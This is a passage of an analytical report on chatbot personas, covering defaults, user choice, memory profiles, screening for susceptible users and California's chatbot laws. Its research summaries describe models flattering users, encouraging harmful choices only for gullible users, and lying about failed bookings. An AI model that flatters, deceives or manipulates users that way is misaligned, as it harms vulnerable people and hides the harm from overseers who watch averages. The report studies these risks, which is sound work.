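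The adaptive chatbot may not have imitated users very well. On average, its language was no closer to the user's than the fixed chatbot's was, and adapting only kept the similarity from declining as the conversation went on. The experiment is therefore better evidence against frequent, unexplained changes of tone than against matching a user's style well.

The evidence in favour of choice is weaker. Rapport averaged 3.96 among people who had described their own avatar and 3.53 among those who had picked a ready-made one, but neither group differed significantly from people with no avatar, who averaged about 3.8, judging by the published tests. Picking from a gallery, the kind of choice that ChatGPT's list of personalities offers, produced the lowest rapport of the three. Brandt and Wang attribute the difference between the two avatar groups to creative effort, because people tend to value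 what they helped make.

All of these results are also fragile. Researchers who test seven outcomes will sometimes find a significant effect by chance, and Brandt and Wang corrected for this in one of their exploratory analyses. Applying the same correction to the seven main results for each factor leaves none significant. The difference in perceived adaptiveness, which was not among the seven, is less fragile.

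The experiment also doesn't directly compare choice with automatic matching, because participants chose a picture while the software adjusted the tone. A direct comparison would give one group a tone they had picked, a second group a tone the system picked, and a third group a tone a stranger picked. If the first group did no better than the third, choosing a tone would not have helped people find one that suited them. The trial would need to measure dependence as well as rapport.

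### How many people change the default?

Letting users choose a persona makes little difference to people who never change the settings. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, writes that most people have never opened ChatGPT's tone settings. This is a technology columnist's impression, based partly on people she knows, and she gives no figures. OpenAI could count the accounts with changed settings, but its help pages don't include the number.

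One reason to expect a low figure is OpenAI's finding that many people prefer simple, guided control to a large number of settings. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, reported it in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, an essay that accompanied the new personalities in November 2025. The 0.1% of users who still chose GPT-4o on a given day are a poor guide to that figure because they were choosing a model, not a tone.

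A low figure would also be ambiguous, since people may leave a setting alone because they like it, don't know it exists, or keep meaning to change it. A company could test this by randomly starting new users on either a warm persona or a plain one, with the same menu available to both groups. If 90% of each group still had their original persona six months later, the default would have determined which persona most of them used. Users' preferences would have determined it if both groups had ended up with the same mix of personas.

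Suppose one user in ten changes the persona and gains 5 points of satisfaction on a 100-point scale. The average gain across all users is 0.5 points. Improving the default by 0.6 points for the other nine would do slightly more good in total. Companies that offer a choice of personas therefore still need to choose the default carefully, especially as they keep changing it. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new default model that used fewer gratuitous emoji (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026), and users who had never opened the settings got the new style too.

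### If most people want a more humanlike chatbot

Users who do choose a persona may choose badly. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had participants in ten countries talk with a chatbot for four minutes, then asked whether they would prefer a more or less humanlike AI. Of the participants, 76.2% answered "more" or "much more". Almost 68% had already rated the chatbot as humanlike, so at least four in ten both found it humanlike and wanted it to be more so. This preference was stronger in countries culturally more distant from the United States.

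Participants were answering a survey question that mentioned no drawbacks, and they didn't have to live with the result. It is also unclear what they were asking for. They had judged human-likeness largely by the flow of conversation, so someone annoyed by stilted replies might ask for a more humanlike chatbot but mean a smoother one. Turning up ChatGPT's warmth would not make the conversation flow better.

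Fang and colleagues did not find that a more engaging voice increased dependence, so even if users do prefer warmth, that would not show that they choose what makes them dependent. Their first choice may not last, though, because the appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot can fade within weeks.

The greater risk may be in who chooses warmth. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users are prone to dependence, and that 40% of them choose an optional warm persona, compared with 10% of everyone else:

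| Invented figures | Prone to dependence | Others | Share prone to dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the warm persona | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| Keep the plain default | 30 | 855 | 3% |

Users prone to dependence are about five times as common among those who choose the warm persona, even if the persona harms nobody. A survey that found more dependence in this group would therefore be weak evidence that warmth causes it. But if warmth harms these users, letting users choose exposes 20 of them, while a warm default that nobody changed would expose all 50.

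### The argument from autonomy

Many adults would object to a company deciding how much warmth is good for them. One reader who commented on Simo's essay hoped OpenAI would lean towards "autonomy and adult agency" rather than paternalism. The reader described ChatGPT as something like a friend that had helped during their recovery from psychological abuse and was available at three in the morning, when people were not. The reader said this support gave them more patience with other people and strengthened those relationships.

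One person's account can't show how often this happens, but the argument doesn't require it to be common. People who benefit from a warm chatbot and people who are harmed by one may want it equally, so wanting one isn't a sign of harm. Adults also choose friends, doctors and therapists partly for their manner, and usually know more about their own lives than a software company does. The commenter adds that if careful companies refuse to offer warmth, people will get it from less scrupulous ones.

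Simo accepts much of this but distinguishes what people want in the moment from what they want over time. She writes that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might make him always agree with her, which would clearly be a bad idea. Her example supports limits on flattery much better than limits on warmth, because a warm friend can disagree. Even agreement is not always a fault. Another commenter wants pushback from people but consistency from tools, and finds it paternalistic when a model argues during a task.

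The autonomy argument is weakest where users don't know what they are choosing. They can tell within a few replies whether a chatbot is warm, but not whether it makes more mistakes. A person who asks for a kinder tone has not agreed to worse medical information. To respect the user's choice, the company must therefore either keep accuracy the same in every tone or tell users how it differs. A user who has become dependent may also defend a setting they would once have rejected, though it would be unfair to assume this of everyone who defends a warm chatbot.

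Companies have a financial interest in which persona is the default. A company that earns money from engagement has a reason to say that users want a warm default, while one that pays for every reply has a reason to say that a colder default protects them.

### Making the choice an informed one

A chatbot could ask new users to choose a tone before their first conversation, so that they don't have to find the setting in a menu. OpenAI's help page already shows how each personality would answer the same questions, and these examples could help users choose. Someone could compare replies to "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" and pick the one they would rather receive. But their choice would reflect a first impression, so the chatbot should probably ask again after a month, when the novelty has had time to fade.

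Some people won't choose a persona, so developers still need a default, and a neutral one is hard to define. OpenAI calls ChatGPT's Default neutral, but in one of its examples, the Default reply to a request for a space game opens with "Nice" and a rocket emoji. Komando complains that it opens with a compliment when someone asks whether a plan is any good. It might be more useful to start with the tone that does the least harm to people who never change it, since developers can test for that.

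Reminders can help people notice how their use is changing. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced optional break reminders and quiet hours for Claude, along with a monthly recap of a user's topics, most active day and peak hour (*Release notes*, 2026). The notes don't report any results. The reminders reach only people who turn them on, and someone who is losing sleep to late conversations may be the least likely to do so. A recap could also show people how their use had changed since they picked a warmer tone, which would help them judge that choice.

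Brandt and Wang recommend visible controls, such as a style dial, and list them among the ideas researchers should test next. Researchers could randomly assign new users to an ordinary settings menu, a question at first use, or the same question at first use and again after a month with a summary of their use. They would need to record which tones users kept, how often users accepted wrong answers, and whether users became more dependent or lonelier.

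Users also need an easy way to undo their choice. ChatGPT lets them return any setting to Default, but this may not restore the original tone, because saved memories and written instructions can override the chosen personality. A person who once asked for encouragement and now wants plain answers may have to find and delete that request as well. A single button that showed everything affecting the tone, and let the user clear it without erasing unrelated memories, would make the choice easier to reverse.

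## When the system infers a persona for the user

Saved memories can change a chatbot's manner even when it has no persona setting and the user has never asked for a particular tone. A language model adapts its replies to all the text it receives, which may include notes about the user.

### From a conversation to a changed tone

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps that memory systems typically follow. Software extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones when the user comes back, and inserts them into the text that the model reads before replying. Suppose a man asking for dinner recipes mentions that his wife left in March, and the system notes that he is separated and lives alone. In June he asks whether it would be wrong to skip a friend's wedding. Because the model reads the note along with his question, it may answer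 more gently and may also be more likely to tell him that staying home is fine. The note may therefore change the advice as well as the tone, and he may not realize that either has anything to do with what he said when he asked for recipes.

These changes can accumulate. Fabes and colleagues argue that by the 500th exchange a user is talking to a different chatbot than at the tenth, and that the user has helped change it.

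A model can also adapt within a single conversation, without any memory system. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who became steadily more attached to a chatbot, such as Ray, a recently widowed retiree who opens with small talk. For up to 12 exchanges, the simulated user pressed the chatbot to accept that it had feelings, to return affection, to take the place of human company, or all of these. In control conversations, the user did not press for any of these. According to the main judge, also a language model, all eight chatbots accepted more humanlike descriptions of themselves and more attachment when the user pressed for them. Six became significantly more accommodating overall when the user pressed in every way at once.

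The comparison almost guarantees some of this increase, since a chatbot can't return affection that nobody has offered. A second judge also reached the opposite conclusion on 10 of the 24 planned comparisons. However, both judges ranked the chatbots in the same order, and chatbots from the same company behaved much more alike than those from different companies. Singh and colleagues infer that the drift depends on how companies train their models, which the companies could change.

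### What ChatGPT noted about its users

In October 2026, news outlets reported that ChatGPT might be building psychological profiles of its users (e.g. Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes*, 2026). The coverage was based on *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested copies of their data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donated them to the study. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people. The other 15 had none, so a social media post that said ChatGPT was profiling "every user" overstated the finding.

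| What the entry contained | Share of entries | Share of the 65 people with at least one such entry |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |
| Personal data as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health | 7% | 54% |

Only 4% of the entries followed a message with words such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted, although a keyword search will have missed some requests phrased differently. Users can review and delete entries. Tech Times UK notes that the findings don't show that OpenAI broke its policies, but they seem inconsistent with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT should not store sensitive details such as health information unless the user asks it to.

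Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded emotions, which is about 7% of all entries. But some entries contained the information a system would need to identify a susceptible user. One noted that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family, and wanted more companionship. Another noted that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

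Most entries were fairly accurate. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 77% of them as stated or paraphrased from what the user had written and 14% as logical inferences. It found weak or no support for the remaining 9%, though some of these may have come from uploaded files it could not see. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana. That inference is reasonable, but a system that infers musical taste this way could also infer loneliness.

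### Does a stored profile make a model more sycophantic?

The memory study examined what ChatGPT stored, not how the entries affected its replies. Other researchers have tested the effect on replies by giving models information about a user and checking whether the models become more sycophantic. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes three ways this can happen: a model may repeat a belief the user holds strongly, flatter an identity that matters to them, or defer to expertise they claim to have.

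In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations in which 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the narrator had done anything wrong.

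| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

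A short profile affected three models more than the full conversations behind it did. Jain and colleagues suggest that this may be because the profile came with an instruction to personalize. In the two models they checked, the accuracy of the model's guess about the student's personality made no significant difference. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that contained nothing about the user. Much of the extra sycophancy therefore seems to have been a general shift towards agreement rather than flattery tailored to each student. Political explanations, however, moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views.

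A larger experiment with invented users found a smaller effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional person. They counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the person just before the message raised the average rate across 14 models by 7 percentage points, from roughly 22%. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

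A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the profile's content, not just its presence. The effect shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. A developer could do this and still use memory for other tasks, since checking a sum doesn't require personal details such as a user's divorce.

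The way a system writes its notes also affects how often a model adopts a user's mistakes. Bensal and colleagues simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models questions to which that misconception gave the wrong answer. For questions a model got right without any context, they measured how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it read the whole earlier conversation, but 18% to 41% of the time when it read notes made by one of three commercial memory systems. On scientific and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

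Mem0, the worst of the three systems, added an average of just 47 tokens (words or parts of words) to each moral question. Its notes tended to keep the user's opinion and drop the assistant's correction. Replacing them with summaries of both sides of the conversation cut the rate on moral questions from 41% to 13%. Mem0's rate was also only 7% when the simulated user had admitted the mistake. The damage therefore came largely from one-sided notes, which a developer can fix, rather than from memory itself.

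These experiments show that stored information about a user can change the substance of an answer and not just its tone. They don't show how often memory makes ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini sycophantic in ordinary use. Bensal and colleagues planted a misconception in every conversation, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote messages to provoke agreement, and Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because companies don't give researchers direct access to theirs.

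### Learning which users to flatter

A model might also learn to behave badly only with the users who are easiest to sway. This worry goes back to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft. Most users approved of sensible advice. A few approved of encouragement to give in, and their background information described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

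Even when gullible users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the model wasn't told that these users were gullible but their background information differed in other ways.

Some invented approval rates show why training would favour this:

| The model's behaviour | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Average approval |
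|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 20% | 80% | 78.8% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement for the susceptible only | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

The targeting can happen without anyone intending it, because it produces the highest average. A company that looked only at the average would see a small improvement. This matters in practice because OpenAI tests promising models on a small number of users and looks at aggregate measures, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

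Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful replies worked better in some settings, but after filtering, a ticket-booking chatbot that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned to talk users out of booking instead.

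All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers gave the susceptible ones a recognizable background. Susceptibility is harder to infer in real people. Later work has confirmed only some of the findings.

Training on approval changes how a chatbot treats real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more heart reactions. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts and had a noticeably bubblier tone, but it scored lower for helpfulness and safety. When pushed too far, the training produced farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users gave hearts to only about one reply in 1,000, often in conversations where they were bonding with the chatbot. A few affectionate users could therefore make the chatbot warmer for everyone, which is the opposite of targeting.

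The average rater doesn't seem to reward flattery much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings and found that people chose the more agreeable of two replies only slightly more often, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This is reassuring about the typical user, but the typical user in the experiment by Williams and colleagues also gave good feedback.

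Models already respond to signs of how a user will take disagreement. The 14 models in the profile experiment agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to being contradicted, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. The extra errors made by models that researchers had trained to be warm were more common when users expressed sadness. None of these studies found a released chatbot that had learned to exploit a small group of users, which would go well beyond these patterns. A company could test for this by asking its chatbot the same questions with pairs of user profiles that differ only in how lonely or dependent the person seems.

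### A label that could protect or persuade

A system that matched personas to people's susceptibility would have to infer things about them that they had never stated. It might infer loneliness from late-night conversations that never mention anyone else, or a readiness to anthropomorphize from how often someone asks the chatbot how it is feeling. These inferences would be sensitive even if each message were harmless to store.

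The effect on the user then depends on who acts on that conclusion. Suppose a chatbot has inferred that a woman is lonely and thinks of it as a friend. It could stop saying that it missed her and ask about the sister she used to mention. A companion app could use the same information to make its goodbye sadder on the day her subscription is due to end. A company might collect such information about its users to help them, then use it to keep them subscribed when it needed revenue. Anyone who stole it would have a list of people who are unusually easy to persuade.

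Banning companies from storing such labels would help only partly. Dash and colleagues got openly available language models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, using fewer than 100 examples from five users, and the best model's notes were fairly close in meaning to the real ones. Anyone who has the conversations can therefore recreate much of the profile, so deleting a label does little good if the company keeps the transcripts.

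### Screening a million users

Even a company with good intentions would make many mistakes. Suppose that 100,000 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 users are susceptible to harm from a warm persona. A screening system detects 70% of them, but also wrongly flags 20% of everyone else:

| Invented figures | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 70,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Not susceptible | 180,000 | 720,000 | 900,000 |
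| Total | 250,000 | 750,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 28% of the people the system flags are susceptible, and it misses 30,000 who are. Most flags are incorrect even though the test classifies most people in each group correctly, because people who aren't susceptible outnumber those who are by nine to one. If just 1% of users were susceptible, only 3.4% of the people flagged by the same test would be susceptible. With 10% susceptible, most flags would be correct only if the system flagged fewer than 8% of the people who aren't susceptible.

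These accuracy figures may also be too high. In the experiment by Basoah and colleagues, the correlation between IDAQ scores and responses was 0.20 at most. If a screening score predicted susceptibility no better than that, flagging the 250,000 highest scorers would catch about 37,000 susceptible people instead of 70,000, assuming that screening scores and susceptibility both followed a bell curve. Picking 250,000 users at random would catch 25,000.

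The harm done by a wrong flag depends on how the chatbot changes. If it merely drops its emojis, the 180,000 people lose very little. If it becomes curt, refuses to discuss feelings or keeps recommending a therapist, they could lose something they value, such as help with stress or with a difficult conversation. They might not know why it had changed, and some would assume that they had done something wrong. If the plainer persona benefits each susceptible person equally and harms each wrongly flagged person equally, the benefit per person must be about 2.6 times the harm per person to break even. No trial has yet shown that a plainer persona benefits susceptible people.

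The system would make more mistakes about some users than others. Autistic adults tend to anthropomorphize more, so a system that looked for anthropomorphic language would probably flag them more often, whether or not a warm persona harmed them. It would also flag people who write openly about their feelings more often than people who hide them. To keep the persona she liked, a user who learned this might stop mentioning that she was lonely, and the system would then lose the information it needed to help her.

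### The case for inferring anyway

Inference may still be the only way to protect people who never open a settings page. The users who most need a plainer chatbot may be the least likely to ask for one. If the company infers nothing and keeps the same default for everyone, all 100,000 susceptible users in the example keep the persona that harms them. Banks similarly question unusual payments before customers report fraud, and accept that many of the payments they stop will be genuine.

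ChatGPT already infers one sensitive characteristic, the user's age. OpenAI began using age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The system considers signals such as when someone uses ChatGPT, how long the account has existed and the age the user gave (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*). Accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18 get extra protections, including blocks on graphic violence and sexual roleplay. A prediction can change, so an adult's account that worked normally last month may move to the teenage version. Users get an email when this happens and can verify their age to reverse it (OpenAI, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*).

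TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has wrongly placed adults in the teenage version, and that they may need to provide an official ID or a selfie video to get out. A wrong guess can therefore lead people to hand over more personal information than they otherwise would.

Age is also an easier basis for choosing a persona than loneliness. An adult can prove their age, but no document shows that someone isn't lonely or wouldn't become dependent on a chatbot. Most people accept that children need protections that adults don't, but many adults would resent a company deciding they were too fragile for a friendly tone.

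A milder response would make some of these mistakes easier to bear. A chatbot that suspected a user was becoming dependent could stop implying that it had feelings, tell the user it had made its tone plainer, and offer to change it back. Someone wrongly flagged could then restore the original tone without proving anything. But users who were correctly flagged could also restore it, and those most attached to the warm persona would probably be the first to do so.

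## Comparing the possible rules for persona settings

A chatbot that makes its tone plainer and then offers to undo the change combines inference with choice. It is easier to see what each contributes by first comparing five simpler rules:

| Rule | Who gets a warm persona | What the company must know about a user |
|---|---|---|
| Warm default | Everyone | Nothing |
| Neutral default | Nobody | Nothing |
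| User choice | Those who ask for it | What the user asks for |
| Inference by trait | Everyone except people who seem susceptible to harm | Signs of loneliness, dependence or a tendency to anthropomorphize |
| Variation by task | Everyone, but only in some conversations | What the user wants at the moment |

Only the last rule is meant to change the persona for the same user from one hour to the next. A user might get a brisk answer about a spreadsheet at noon and a gentle one about a bad dream at midnight.

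### Varying the persona by task

People seem to want a chatbot's manner to vary with the task. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people talked with a GPT-4.1 chatbot whose personality they could adjust with eight sliders. Each slider ran from 1 to 5 and controlled one trait: decency, engagement, profoundness, vibrancy, serviceability (roughly, helpfulness), subservience, neuroticism or instability. Everyone did three tasks in random order: talking through the stress of a big deadline, making sense of a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and planning how to lead a team in which one member did little and another had conflicting ideas.

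Participants set all eight sliders before each conversation, which lasted six exchanges, and could move one slider after each exchange. The researchers then grouped similar final settings. These were the most common groups:

| Task | Share of participants | Traits set high on average |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 46.7% | Serviceability, decency, engagement, vibrancy, profoundness |
| Deadline | 38.3% | Serviceability |
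| Nightmare | 58.3% | Serviceability, profoundness, engagement, decency |
| Team | 58.3% | Serviceability, decency |

Most people wanted more depth and engagement for the nightmare than for the team. But for the deadline, nearly half wanted a lively, supportive chatbot and more than a third wanted a calm assistant, so a system that chose one persona per task would have given many of them the wrong one, even if it recognized the task perfectly.

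The experiment also doesn't show what people want when they ask for facts, which is an important case. The researchers classed the deadline conversation as "informational", but it was about feeling overwhelmed. There was only one scenario for each kind of support, so the differences may be specific to these scenarios.

How people adjusted the sliders also varied by conversation. During the nightmare conversation, 63.3% moved traits up and down in reaction to the chatbot, while in the team conversation 48.3% mostly kept their settings. The pattern for the deadline conversation is unclear because the paper's results section classes 63.3% of participants as active experimenters, but its discussion section describes most of them as steady.

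Participants' trust in AI generally averaged 3.57 before they used the chatbot, and their trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 afterwards. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that using the system increased trust. But the two ratings measure different things, and nobody used a version with a fixed persona, which might have done just as well. A quarter of the participants said moving the sliders had little effect. The study also didn't record whether what people preferred helped them.

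### Why purpose is easier to observe than personality

A message usually shows what its writer wants. Someone who pastes in a broken formula wants it fixed, but the formula doesn't show whether they are lonely. A system can act on a purpose immediately and then forget it, but to infer a trait it has to combine evidence from many conversations and store the result.

Mistakes about a user's purpose are also easier to notice and correct than mistakes about their susceptibility. A user who wants a formula but gets sympathy can write "just fix it", while someone wrongly classed as prone to dependence may never find out. Researchers can check a system's guesses about purpose by asking people to label the same messages, but they have no comparable record of who is susceptible to a warm persona.

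After the first reply, though, the persona can influence the user's purpose. Li and colleagues found that, among people who had come to Agnes AI to socialize, the relational persona raised a measure of the variety in their changes of purpose by 11.8%. If a warm reply led someone from a tax question to talking about their marriage, and the chatbot responded by becoming even warmer, it would be adapting to a situation it had helped to create.

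A user's purpose is also a weak indicator of who is at risk. A widowed man who needs company and a student who is avoiding her friends may both open a chatbot to talk, and a rule based on purpose would give them the same persona.

### The rules applied to a million users

The choice of rule depends on the size of the benefits and harms, as an invented example shows. As in the earlier screening example, 100,000 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 users are susceptible to harm from a warm persona. The screening system flags 70,000 of them, along with 180,000 ordinary users, and everyone it flags gets a neutral persona.

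Suppose that, compared with a neutral persona, a warm one is worth +1 to each ordinary user and −h to each susceptible user. If h is 5, the harm to one susceptible user equals the benefit to five ordinary ones. Suppose also that 60% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users would choose warmth if they had to pick. In thousands, the results are:

| Rule | Ordinary users with warmth | Susceptible users with warmth | Total value |
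|---|---|---|---|
| Warm default | 900 | 100 | 900 − 100h |
| Neutral default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User choice | 540 | 90 | 540 − 90h |
| Inference by trait | 720 | 30 | 720 − 30h |

The warm default is best if h is below about 2.6, inference is best between that value and 24, and the neutral default is best above 24. User choice is never the best rule, because inference gives warmth to more of the people who benefit from it and fewer of the people it harms.

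However, these totals assume that warmth benefits even the ordinary users who would decline it. Suppose instead that those 360,000 people know what suits them and would each lose 1 by receiving it. If the screening system flags them as often as it flags other ordinary users, the totals become:

| Rule | Total value |
|---|---|
| Warm default | 180 − 100h |
| Neutral default | 0 |
| User choice | 540 − 90h |
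| Inference by trait | 144 − 30h |

User choice is now best up to h = 6, and the neutral default is best beyond that. Inference is never best, because it gives warmth to 288,000 ordinary users who dislike it. Whether choice or inference is better therefore depends partly on how well ordinary users judge what is good for them.

A company could combine the two by offering the choice only to people it hadn't flagged. With the second set of assumptions, the total would be 432 − 27h, which is better than choice alone if h is above about 1.7 and better than the neutral default if h is below 16. But the company would refuse warmth to 108,000 ordinary users who wanted it and would have benefited.

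Variation by task isn't in the tables because its value depends on which conversations produce the benefits and harms. Suppose using the warm persona only in personal conversations kept 80% of its benefit and removed 70% of its harm. With the first set of assumptions, the total would be 720 − 30h, the same as for inference, and the company wouldn't have to label anyone as susceptible. The harm might fall that much if most of it came from wrong answers to factual questions. If it came mainly from attachment, which probably grows in personal conversations, most of it would remain.

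#### Which of these quantities have researchers measured?

Researchers have measured very few of them. Nobody knows how many users are susceptible, and no trial has established h for any group. The benefit to ordinary users is also uncertain, because a persona's engagement rating does not measure their welfare.

Most participants in the ten-country study said they wanted a more humanlike AI, but that doesn't show how many would choose a warm persona from a menu, or whether susceptible users would choose it more often than others.

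The screening system's accuracy is also invented. If the system flagged the same number of people but was no more accurate than the IDAQ, it would catch only about 37,000 susceptible users. The first total for inference would then fall to 687 − 63h, and inference would be the best rule only if h were between about 5.8 and 10.9, instead of between 2.6 and 24.

Even good measurements wouldn't settle the question, because adding up benefits and harms is a moral choice. If h is 2, the warm default has the highest total in the first table, but it leaves 100,000 people worse off. Someone who thinks preventing serious harm matters more than providing small pleasures might prefer a neutral default at a much lower h than the table suggests.

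### Fixed limits with a variable tone

A company can also try to reduce h, which would improve every rule that gives susceptible people a warm persona. One proposal is to set three limits for every user but let the tone vary by choice or by task:

- The chatbot is honest about being an AI.
- It does not exploit loneliness, for example by pleading with a user to stay or suggesting that friends understand them less well.
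- It meets the same factual standards in every tone.

Because these limits apply to everyone, they protect susceptible people whom a screening system would miss. If h were 8 without the limits, user choice would total −180, and a neutral default would be better. If the limits halved h to 4 without reducing the benefit to anyone else, user choice would total +180. No trial has measured how much such limits reduce harm.

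Jayasiriwardene and colleagues similarly recommend guaranteeing engagement, decency and serviceability while letting users adjust neuroticism, instability and subservience. But they chose the guaranteed traits because participants valued them and seldom changed them, not because they prevent harm. A very engaging chatbot could be bad for someone who already talks to it until three in the morning. Subservience could easily become sycophancy, so a company would need to limit how far users could increase it.

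Honest warmth could still lead to dependence, which the proposal does not solve. Its supporters can reply that it would at least remove some causes of harm, and that a company could still offer heavy users break reminders or a plainer tone.

Companies may also interpret a phrase such as "exploit loneliness" very narrowly. Limits that named specific behaviours would leave them less room to do so. Testers can check, for example, whether a chatbot discourages people from leaving or presents a purchase as necessary to continue the relationship.

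Some adults want a chatbot to play a character who loves them, and will object that they know it is fiction. The honesty limit need not forbid this, because a user who asks for a love story hasn't been deceived about who is writing it. The difference between fiction and deception may become less clear after six months of the same story, so an occasional reminder seems reasonable even if it spoils the mood.

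The third limit may be the hardest to meet, and a company that took it seriously might offer fewer warm options than its users wanted. A neutral persona for everyone would be simpler, but it would deny warmth to people who benefit from it. A tested neutral default with optional warmth would avoid that problem, and most people would probably keep the default.

### What the law requires

California and China have already made some limits compulsory. Their laws differ in which chatbots they cover and in how much they protect adults.

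#### California

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. The text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The law gives companies these duties:

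- **For all users:** disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
- **For people at risk of suicide or self-harm:** maintain and publish a protocol for preventing harmful content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.
- **For users the company knows are minors:** disclose that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and encouragement.

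A second law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, will replace the duties towards minors with much stricter ones. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025.

The new duties start on 1 July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). But the bill sets no separate date for deleting the old ones, and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed. The duties towards known minors may therefore lapse for six months.

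Several of the new duties directly restrict a chatbot's persona. Companies that admit users under 18 must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in the child, or claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery
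- discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to maintain the relationship.

By default, the chatbot must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change these limits. Long-term memory is off by default, with some exceptions for 16- and 17-year-olds.

A company must either determine users' ages, mainly from data supplied by the device's operating system or app store, or apply the protections to everyone. If it applied them to everyone, adults would also get the children's persona, and they would have the same time limits unless the company actually knew they were not children. The law could therefore lead some companies to adopt a single restrained default, even though its purpose is to protect minors.

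The penalties are large enough to influence that decision. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation, or up to $15 million if it affects 1,000 children. Companies must also assess a new or substantially modified chatbot's risks to children before releasing it. An update counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes the chatbot's "functionality or performance", so it is not entirely clear whether a change of tone alone would count.

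Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he objected to preventing young people from using AI tools altogether. Limits on a persona can amount to a ban if companies have no practical way to comply with them.

#### China

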